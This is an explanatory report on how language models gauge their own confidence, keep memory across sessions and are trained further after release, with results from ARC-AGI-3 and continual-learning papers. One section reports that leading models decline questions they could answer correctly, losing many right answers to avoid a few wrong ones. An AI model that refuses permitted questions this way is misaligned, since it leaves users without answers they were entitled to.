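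For each question, the model produces several replies with a confidence score for every sentence. The researchers estimate its internal confidence from how consistent its sampled answers are, and count the share of sentences whose stated score comes close to that estimate. The model also predicts this share itself. Replies with an above-average match get extra weight in training, multiplied by 1 + Z, where

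Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

A reply thus has the most influence when its confidence scores fit the model's behaviour and the model correctly judges how well they fit.

Training Qwen3-8B with the extra weighting on 2,000 examples from one trivia dataset raised its average match across ten datasets from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Standard reinforcement learning without the weighting gave 0.51. The difference was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 0.84 with the weighting and 0.77 without it. Prompts designed to make models reflect on their uncertainty raised Qwen's match to only 0.63 and lowered its accuracy from 55% to 51%.

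A good match does not mean the confidence is accurate. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time can report 99% confidence and get a perfect score for the match. With the extra weighting, Llama's match improved, but its Brier score worsened from 0.20 to 0.26.

### Correcting the numbers from outside

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence scores without changing the model itself. For a probability q, it divides the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), by a number T and converts the result back into a probability. With T = 2, 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75%, and 50% stays the same. A developer chooses the T that makes the scores best fit a set of answers marked right or wrong.

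The correction does not change how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. A wrong answer that scored as high as the right ones still does, so its confidence score can't be used to detect the mistake.

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found something similar with a more flexible correction. They combined two confidence ratings from Google's Gemma 4, one given before each answer and one after. This reduced the calibration error to 0.04, from about 0.47 and 0.52 for the separate ratings. But the combined score's AUROC was 0.70, little better than the 0.66 of the rating given after the answer.

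### Having a signal and acting on it

Better monitoring is useful only if something acts on it. Before nine models attempted a problem, Cao and colleagues asked them how likely they were to solve it, and afterwards how likely their answer was to be right. Both ratings predicted success, but the models did not consistently reason for longer on problems where their confidence was low.

The researchers then built a harness that used the ratings to control Claude Sonnet 4.6. After each attempt, a small classifier, fitted on 100 separate problems, decides whether to accept the answer or try again. A new attempt receives the earlier answers and the model's stated reasons for doubt, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead the model to repeat the same mistake. If there are several attempts, another model call chooses between them without seeing the confidence ratings, because these hardly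 differ between attempts at the same problem.

Across 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9% with no change to the weights, while the average cost per problem rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every problem and letting a model choose among them gave 53.7% and cost $1.42. The gain came from problems where the model's confidence, rated after its first answer, was low or middling. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on low-confidence problems and fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones.

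It is less clear how much of this gain comes from self-knowledge. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the harness got 47.0% right, and a version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, got 45.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the harness ran from 37% to 57%, so the test was too small to tell the two versions apart. Of the nine models, only Sonnet gave ratings that passed all the researchers' checks for sensitivity and calibration, so the method might work less well with the others.

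The paper's title also overstates the case if it means that models never act on their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that internal confidence signals help determine whether a model abstains, though it leaves open whether this holds when models reason at length. Ackerman also found that confidence had some influence on models' choices in a delegation game. Models seem to use their confidence somewhat when they can abstain or delegate, and much less when they decide how much effort to put into a task.

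### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model estimated how much probability it would give to the right option. On topics kept out of the training data, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated in words. Part of the difference may come from the method of measurement, since the 0.73 was measured with a probe that reads the model's activations.

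The trained confidence followed different things on different questions. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one Qwen model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On unfamiliar medical topics the correlation with accuracy was 0.81, but the correlation with consistency was 0.94. Consistency here means how far the model concentrates its probability on one option:

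consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of its answer and M the number of options. Suppose a model puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three. Its consistency is about 0.88, although its chance of giving the right answer is 1%. Far from the training data, the trained models tended to report high confidence in such cases.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its accuracy on familiar topics much as an outside observer would, by seeing how often it is right. This knowledge doesn't extend to other topics. A model can use the consistency of its answers to estimate its accuracy on any question, but this fails when the model is consistently wrong. In Koriat's account, human confidence has the same weakness.

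This may explain why some training methods transfer better than others. Damani and colleagues reward confidence that matches accuracy, and their model's calibration error rose from 0.03 on the training task to 0.21 elsewhere. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues train confidence to match consistency, and their Qwen model scored between 0.82 and 0.86 on all ten datasets. Matching confidence to consistency transfers more easily to new subjects, but it protects users less from mistakes the model makes every time.

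### The cost of declining too often

A model that declines questions to avoid mistakes can also decline some it would have answered correctly. Park and colleagues found that leading models can often answer questions they say they do not know. GPT-5.2 answered 54% of such trivia questions correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 82%.

Sonnet said it did not know the answer to about 18 questions in every 100. Declining them all would have avoided about 3 wrong answers and lost about 15 right ones. Under the penalty rule, that would improve its score only if each mistake lost more than about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 82%. A person checking drug doses might want a threshold that high or higher, while someone playing a trivia game would much rather have the 15 answers. Users rarely say which situation they are in, as Kalai and colleagues note, so a model usually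 has to judge how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

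## What does a deployed model keep from one session to the next, compared with a person?

A colleague of several years usually knows whether a wrong name in a meeting brief would be a small embarrassment or a disaster. A deployed model has that information only if its weights contain it or software puts it back into the context window. People have several kinds of memory that work at different speeds, and a deployed model has rough counterparts to only some of them.

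### How people remember

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why the brain might need separate systems for fast and slow learning. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores single episodes. The cortex learns what many episodes have in common, because it learns slowly, through small changes to connections that many memories share. In a process called consolidation, the hippocampus later replays its episodes, partly during sleep, and the cortex gradually learns from them.

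The three researchers used a small neural network that knew facts about plants and animals to show why fast learning in shared connections is risky. When they taught it only about penguins, birds that swim but cannot fly, it learned quickly but lost some of what it knew about other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with older examples, it learned more slowly but kept its earlier knowledge. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that replay from the hippocampus gives the cortex a similar mixture of old and new.

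Learning a skill usually takes repetition. In 1959 Edward Crossman reported that cigar factory workers were still getting faster after making more than a million cigars. Much of what such workers learn is hard to put into words.

People also forget. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he relearned them. Relearning took about 58% less time after 20 minutes, 34% less after a day and 21% less after a month. He lost most of each list within a day, but the rest faded slowly.

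The patient H.M. showed that a person can lose one of these kinds of memory and keep others. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He could still hold a conversation and remember much of his childhood, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. He once kept the number 584 in mind for about 15 minutes by rehearsing it constantly, and soon afterwards forgot both the number and the task. Over three days, the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes each day, although he did not remember having done it before.

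In one respect, a deployed model retains less than H.M., the patient with amnesia to whom people often compare language models. His tracing improved with practice over three days, while a model with fixed weights would do no better on the third day unless its context held something from the first two. However, a model can read a hundred pages of notes in a few seconds before each attempt, which H.M. could not do, so what it keeps depends largely on what other software stores and gives back to it.

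### A correction in the conversation

Suppose the user with the meeting briefs tells the agent that the handle "mkov" belongs to Maria Kovac, not Mark. The user adds that the agent should check the directory instead of guessing, because a client saw the last mistake. This correction contains a fact, a rule and a reason, and the agent may keep only some of them for the next session.

At first the context window keeps the exact words. Through in-context learning, the model can also apply the rule to other handles, and it may become more careful about job titles, which the user never mentioned. Models have been able to pick up new tasks from a few examples in context since GPT-3 in 2020.

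The model has to process the conversation again at every call, which costs money. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 for text that the provider has cached from an earlier call. Sending a 100,000-token conversation therefore costs 80 cents, or 4 cents if it is cached. The correction adds almost nothing to this, but keeping every conversation would be expensive. If the user's daily sessions averaged 20,000 tokens, a year of them would come to 7.3 million tokens. Processing them once without caching would cost about $58, and they would far exceed a typical context window.

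*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this as a trade-off between detail and duration. The standard attention mechanism preserves information about each token with little compression, but its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Designs that compress the past into a fixed-size state can cover much longer texts, but they lose detail.

When a user corrects a deployed model, only that user benefits, and only until the conversation ends. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that models often learn a new task well in context, but that nobody has a general method for making that learning last beyond the context.

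### When the context fills up

When a long run exceeds the context window, some harnesses delete the oldest messages. If the user corrected the agent early on, this removes the fact, the rule and the reason together. A summary may keep Maria's name but omit the client, which was the reason for the directory check, and a later call may then skip the check when it is slow. Writing a summary takes extra computation, but the calls that follow are shorter and use less.

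The harness also determines what happens to the private reasoning that many models write before they act. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, illustrates how much this matters. Its two-dimensional puzzle games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, and the score depends partly on how many actions a player uses compared with people.

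OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored badly on the benchmark. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of truncating it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

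ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, preserved state | Gap in points | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, preserved state (rounded) |
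|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is more than 35 points at every setting. More effort hardly affected the score with preserved state but usually raised it under the standard harness, probably because the model could reconstruct more of what it had lost. Since the weights were the same in both conditions, most of Astra's failures under the standard harness came from missing information rather than an inability to work out the games. The comparison cannot separate the effect of preserved reasoning from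 that of summaries, because the two changed together. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a provider adapter.

Astra took good notes, in a shorthand it invented for each game. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". But its notes left out things it later needed. Deciding what to write down partly tests metacognition, because the model has to predict what it will not be able to work out again.

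Researchers disagree somewhat about which score to use. ARC Prize reports both because the standard harness compares models under the same simple conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its provider's own tools. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, told The Decoder that settings are fair if they are available to all users and nobody developed them for the test, but he acknowledged that differences between providers make comparisons harder. For judging a product, the adapter is closer to real use, since OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex.

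The results are strong evidence that models can learn quickly within a task. With preserved state and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the results do not show that this learning lasts. The harness preserves the state while the model plays, and playing does not change the weights. The comparison does not measure whether playing one game makes Astra better at the next, or whether it would play the same game better a week later. A person who came back after a week would have forgotten some of the rules but would probably still play better than a beginner.

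### Saved notes and databases

The correction lasts beyond the session only if it is stored outside the context. The simplest way to store it is in a note, such as "Never guess names from handles; check the directory." A 50-token note costs $0.0004 to load at Astra's full price, whether or not the session involves any names. The note usually omits the circumstances, so later sessions lack details such as how serious the mistake was or whether the rule also covers job titles.

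Most chat products now keep notes of this kind. OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved memories in 2024 and let it draw on a user's earlier conversations in 2025. Anthropic added memory to Claude in 2025. Agents for office work and programming, such as Claude Cowork and Codex, have built-in procedures for keeping memories and "skills" (reusable instructions for recurring tasks). According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), people set up these procedures in advance, but the agents can choose what experience to keep within them.

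A model's notes can include programs. In another ARC Prize test, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game, it wrote one program to find routes, then one for combat, then one to predict how the patrols would move. Such a program stores a skill outside the weights, and the model can run it again in a later session if the harness keeps the file. This works when someone can state the skill exactly, as with finding a route through a maze.

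A database can keep much more. The harness stores whole conversations and searches them when a new request arrives. Nothing disappears from the store, but only the passages the search returns go into the context. A new brief that mentions "mkov" will probably retrieve Maria's name, but one that mentions "jlee" may not retrieve the rule against guessing, even though the rule applies just as much.

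Keeping a model's history in an external log and retrieving only the relevant parts can reduce token use. Strands Agents, a software project that uses this method in its own harness, reports that on ARC-AGI-3 the method used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores.

Notes and databases help only the people whose harness loads them, usually one user or team, rather than everyone who uses the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that memory in earlier research systems served only the agent that wrote it, and tests whether different models can use each other's stored experience. Users can keep written notes when they switch to a new model, but not changes to the old model's weights.

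### Do agents with memory improve over time?

An agent may remember facts well without getting better at its work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes many benchmarks for using questions about a fixed history instead of testing whether experience improves later actions. Stored lessons help, but in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, agents that had them still repeated most of their earlier mistakes.

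*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on longer sequences of work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Later levels are new assignments that build on earlier ones, for example by requiring the same tools or depending on a client's known preferences. The weights stay fixed, but the harness keeps its notes and other state from task to task. Claude Code with Opus 5, the best of the 17 systems, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

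These figures do not show how much the agents learned. A system that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level would pass about 46% of the levels and complete about 24% of the tasks, nearly the same as Opus 5. If later levels are harder, a constant pass rate could also hide some learning. The benchmark's median gain of 5.3 percentage points does not measure this learning either, because it comes from letting agents revise a failed submission once after feedback. To measure the benefit of memory, researchers would have to run the same agents with their stored state erased between levels.

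*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave agents a series of research tasks on energy systems, each in a fresh session. One group received cards with insights from earlier tasks, another received shuffled cards as a control, and a third received none. Three of the four models started better with the matching cards than with the shuffled ones, by 2.6 points for Opus 5, 3.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.9 for GPT-5.4. But all three then scored lower on how quickly they converged on a solution. Sonnet started 2.9 points lower with the matching cards but scored 25.6 points higher on convergence.

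In the final results, three of the models did little better with matching cards than with shuffled ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 improved by similar amounts with either kind of card compared with no cards, so the relevance of the notes made little difference for these two models. In some failures, an agent applied an earlier lesson too strongly or replaced a reliable solution with one that fitted the available data too closely.

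Stored lessons can make an agent worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents combined experiences that did not belong together and drew rules that were too general. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems it had built its memory from. Each update rewrote the result of the previous one, so small errors accumulated. In one of the paper's experiments, the agent gained 6.8 points when it could not rewrite old notes, and 26.8 points when it also could not see them while writing new ones.

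In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a related cycle that they call error reproduction. Suppose our agent misspells a handle, finds nothing in the directory and notes that the directory is unreliable. It avoids the directory in later sessions, so its records contain only briefs written without it. When the agent draws new lessons from these records, it may again conclude that it should avoid the directory, even if someone has deleted the original note. Wang and colleagues store the records and outcomes, and have the agent derive fresh guidance from them for each task. This method succeeded more often on new tasks than the other memory designs they tested, and used the fewest model calls on average.

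Both findings fit the theory of complementary learning systems. An agent that immediately turns one episode into a general rule has little chance to find out whether the rule holds in other cases. If it keeps the episodes, it can compare many of them later.

### The next training run

The provider might also collect the conversation and use it to train a future model. This route is the most like consolidation in the cortex. Training makes small changes to weights that the model uses for everything, so a lesson can affect its behaviour without anyone finding and loading a note. Thousands of conversations in which users object to guessed names could teach the next model to look names up.

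A single fact is much less likely to survive. Maria's handle might appear only once in a vast amount of text, and Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts that models are unreliable about such facts. The provider may also remove the name for privacy. Any lesson that survives applies to every user of the new model, including those who would rather it guessed. Training is expensive, although the provider can spread the cost over all its customers, and the user has to wait for the next release. A person's cortex learns from that person's own life, but a provider trains one model on the experience of many people, so the new model may have better general habits and no memory of this particular user.

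### Must lasting learning change the weights?

Some researchers no longer define continual learning by changes to the weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats the harness as another place where a system's abilities can reside. *Continual Learning Exam* writes this as

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e),

where θ is the weights, s is everything the harness keeps, and e is new experience. The update U can change either part or both. For most deployed agents θ′ = θ, so all the learning has to happen in s.

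*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests whether this is enough. It compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two rewrite instructions in the prompt, four fine-tune all the weights, and two compress information into small additions or temporary changes to the weights. The model learns in stages, and after each stage the researchers test it on that stage and on earlier and later ones.

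In the first experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. An automatic method for improving the prompt raised performance on finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only one method in the comparison, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the model close to its previous version, finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

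The second experiment used facts that had changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia. The prompt method learned the most changed facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, where 1 would be perfect. The fine-tuning method that had done best across subjects did worse, with its score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. A reinforcement learning method did better. Keeping old knowledge is useful when a model moves to a new subject, but it can hinder the model when that knowledge is out of date.

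In the third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. The same fine-tuning method reached about 62% accuracy on later years, up from a baseline near 50%, while both prompt methods got worse on later years. This is weaker evidence, because if most shares go up, a model can beat 50% by learning to predict a rise, without understanding the reports.

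The fourth experiment most resembles ordinary work with an agent. The agent carried out chains of steps in an email application, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% without changing its weights. Fine-tuning raised the small model's success from zero to 40.0%, but that model learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts rather than from its own experience. Few ten-step chains succeeded with either method.

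The paper concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these situations, but its results support the narrower claim that repeatedly rewriting one set of instructions for the latest task tends to make them work less well for earlier tasks. None of the eight methods was ordinary database retrieval, which could replace one outdated fact without affecting the others. The main model was also small and did not reason at length, and larger models may make better use of notes.

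On this evidence, Maria's name does not need to be in the weights. A database can hold it, and someone can correct the entry if she changes jobs. The rule about names can go in a note. The case for changing the weights is strongest for something like a sense of what makes a good brief for this user, which might come from hundreds of small reactions that nobody could write down in full.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests combining the routes, so that a system writes notes, retrieves them when needed and later trains on them. This would resemble the brain's division of labour between hippocampus and cortex. The author thinks this may be enough, and that the obstacles may be mostly practical, such as the cost of updating a large model often or differently for each user. But separating learning in context from learning in the weights may itself be a mistake. The brain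 has no such sharp boundary, since its connections change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime.

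## Why is it hard to keep training a model after release, and what has been tried?

Suppose a provider wants to teach a released model what makes a good meeting brief. The obvious method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Each update, called a gradient step, makes small changes to the model's weights to reduce the loss on the current batch of examples. If the batch contains only meeting briefs, the calculation leaves out the effect on chemistry and programming, even though the model uses the same weights for those subjects. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how badly such training can damage what a network has already learned.

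### Forgetting with two weights

The effect appears even in a network with two inputs and two weights:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and the network has learned it with both weights equal to 1. The new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0), but the network outputs 1. Because the second input is 0, w₂ has no effect on this example and training does not change it. Gradient steps raise w₁ to 3. The network now gets the new task right, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 on the old one.

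The network could have fit both tasks. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 it would output 3 and 2, and training on the two examples together would find these values. So a network can forget a task even when it has enough capacity to retain it. Limited capacity can also cause forgetting, since two weights usually could not fit a third, unrelated task exactly. *Nested Learning* (2025), discussed below, treats forgetting as a natural consequence of compressing experience into a limited network.

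Plasticity is a model's ability to learn new things, and stability is its ability to retain what it has already learned. A frozen model has perfect stability and no plasticity. Ordinary fine-tuning in the example has full plasticity, but it makes the model worse at the old task. Most remedies give up some of one to get more of the other.

### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, much as the hippocampus seems to do for the cortex. In the example, replay leads to the weights that solve both tasks. *Transformer* reports that AI companies blend new information with old in this way. They don't need to repeat all of pretraining. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning methods, that continuing to train an existing model is a more practical way to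 update its knowledge than starting again.

Replay protects only what the old examples cover. Someone who adapts an open model usually doesn't have its original training data, and a provider may not be allowed to keep users' conversations. The amount of material to replay also grows as the model learns more. A modern model goes through many stages of training, so its developer has to preserve its ability to follow instructions as well as its factual knowledge.

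Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no stored examples during the new training. It adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and F_i estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. F_i is the average squared gradient, with respect to that weight, of the log-probability of the model's answers on the old task. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly for weights with a larger F_i, and λ scales the whole penalty.

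In the two-weight network, F is 1 for both weights. If the loss on the new task is half the squared error and λ is 1, training stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network then outputs 2 instead of 3 on the new task and 3 instead of 2 on the old one, although other weights would solve both tasks. The penalty is computed for each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how lowering w₂ could make up for raising w₁. With a larger λ, the network would retain more of the old task but learn less of the new one.

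### Changing fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA,

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter contains 131,072, less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so any forgetting lasts only while the adapter is in use.

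Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. A provider could train a separate adapter for every skill, but it would then need a way to choose the right one for each request, and one skill could not easily build on another.

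In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to change only the weights that hold a particular piece of knowledge. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a pool of a million memory slots. For each token, the model reads only 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups.

Training every slot that the model consulted still caused catastrophic forgetting, probably because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore scored each slot with a formula from document search:

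score = share of this batch's lookups × log((|B| + 1) / (b + 1)).

|B| is the number of batches in a sample of general text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that every general batch uses scores zero. One that none of them uses has its share multiplied by about 6.9. To learn a single fact, the method updates only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, for the same amount of new learning. The sparse method used a different optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, but it still forgot less when all three used the same one.

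This is a large improvement, but it was shown only on a small model and only for facts. A few hundred slots may be enough to store a trivia answer but not a sense of what makes a good brief. The method also needs a model with memory layers, which a provider can't simply add to a model it has already trained.

### Training on the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from another source. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model usually writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Training data is "on-policy" when it comes from the current version of the model.

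Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained dozens of versions on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, then tested each on unrelated older abilities. RL improved the new skill and left the older ones nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new skill only by losing older abilities, and the loss was sharpest in mathematics.

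The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to what the model already does. In a smaller experiment, a network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit with the same parity (even or odd). Suppose the network sees a 4 and leans towards answering "2". Supervised training might use "8" as the label, which forces a needless change, while RL rewards "2" because it is also even.

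They measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ_y π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. It is 0 if nothing has changed. A curve based on this one number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose the digit labels that required the least change, supervised training forgot even less than RL. The advantage therefore seems to come from moving the model less, and RL is one way to do that.

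In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it had little effect in most of their tests. The benefit came from training the model on its own current answers. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the researchers collected fresh answers from the model before each pass through the data, which takes less compute than collecting them at every step.

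RL does not entirely prevent forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle both images and text on a varied series of reasoning tasks, and standard RL still caused catastrophic forgetting. They point out that the usual penalty measures how much the model changes on the current task, while forgetting is a change on earlier ones. Their method tries to limit change on earlier tasks without replaying old data. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in robot-control models, but only when RL on the model's own actions was combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA. These results are compatible with RL forgetting less than supervised training, but they make it risky to infer from a small change on the new task that the model has kept its earlier abilities.

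RL also needs a reward, and no automatic check can determine whether a meeting brief is good. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward with an example. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given the request and an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, is given only the request and writes its own answer. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The model learns to do without an example what it can already do with one in its context.

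On a test of tool use, the model solved 42% of problems by itself and all of them with the right example in context. With the example in context, the model served as the teacher, and it stayed close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the examples by supervised fine-tuning. In the main experiment, one model learned three skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones, whereas a model trained by supervised fine-tuning lost each skill as it learned the next.

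A user's corrected brief could serve as such an example. But the method can teach only what the model already understands from an example, and it treats that understanding as fully correct. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, describes this as choosing maximum plasticity, because the method uses the teacher as the full solution rather than just as a hint about which direction to update the student.

### Fast weights, slow weights and sleep

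After release, an ordinary language model's context changes with every token, but its weights stay fixed. *Nested Learning*, from researchers at Google, adds blocks of weights that update at different intervals, for example every hundred, ten thousand or million tokens. The fast blocks pick up new information, while the slow ones retain older knowledge. The researchers call this design Hope.

The first Hope models had 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, according to the publication Transformer. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that the design was enough for continual learning. The model can still forget when all its blocks update at the same time.

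*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) adds periods in which the model receives little or no new input. In the first stage, consolidation, the model activates spare weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what its faster parts have learned. In the second, dreaming, it writes its own practice material and learns from it, and reinforcement learning guides what it writes.

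Researchers tested Hope on translation from Manchu and Kalamang, languages the models had not seen in pretraining. After learning the two languages one after the other, a model that relied on its context alone lost most of its improvement. Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it had learned each language separately.

Another test measured whether a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see:

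| Accuracy on questions | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier self-training method | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four speeds of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| The same without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Dreaming accounts for most of the gain. SEAL, in which a model also produces its own training material, does nearly as well without the new architecture, so good training material may matter more here than the different speeds. The model studied the 200 passages in a single training run, so this test does not show whether it could learn them one at a time over months.

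*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) uses "sleep" for something more limited. When the context window fills up, the model goes over the contents several times and updates a set of fast weights, then clears the window. In one test, it read four strings of 24 binary digits, each removed before the next arrived. It then had to give the first digit that each string would have after a simple rewriting rule was applied a number of times.

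Without the extra passes, accuracy fell quickly as the number of steps rose, even though the amount to remember stayed the same. More passes helped most on the problems with the most steps. A model may therefore need to work on information, not just store it, before losing access to it. But the fast weights start from zero for each new sequence, so this form of sleep does not yet carry anything into a later session.

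### Twenty facts in a row

The simplest form of lasting learning is to add one fact after another. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), using Qwen3 models, mainly one with 4 billion parameters. They invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it permanently into the weights before moving on to the next.

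Some models learned a fact from one statement repeated in two fixed formats. Others learned it from 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge. The test used new questions, such as whether a vessel made of Zorvathine would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen (it would melt).

After training on the twentieth fact, the models trained by repetition correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19, and those trained on varied examples answered 46%. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%, respectively.

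Part of the difference appeared immediately. Just after learning a fact by repetition, a model could often state it but not use it. For example, it might reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C without saying what would happen to the vessel. Training on varied examples nearly closed this gap, but repeating the statement for eight times as many training steps did not.

But a fact's survival depended mainly on how the model learned the facts that came after it. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught one fact and then ten more, and varied the two kinds of training independently:

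| Accuracy on the first fact after ten more | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

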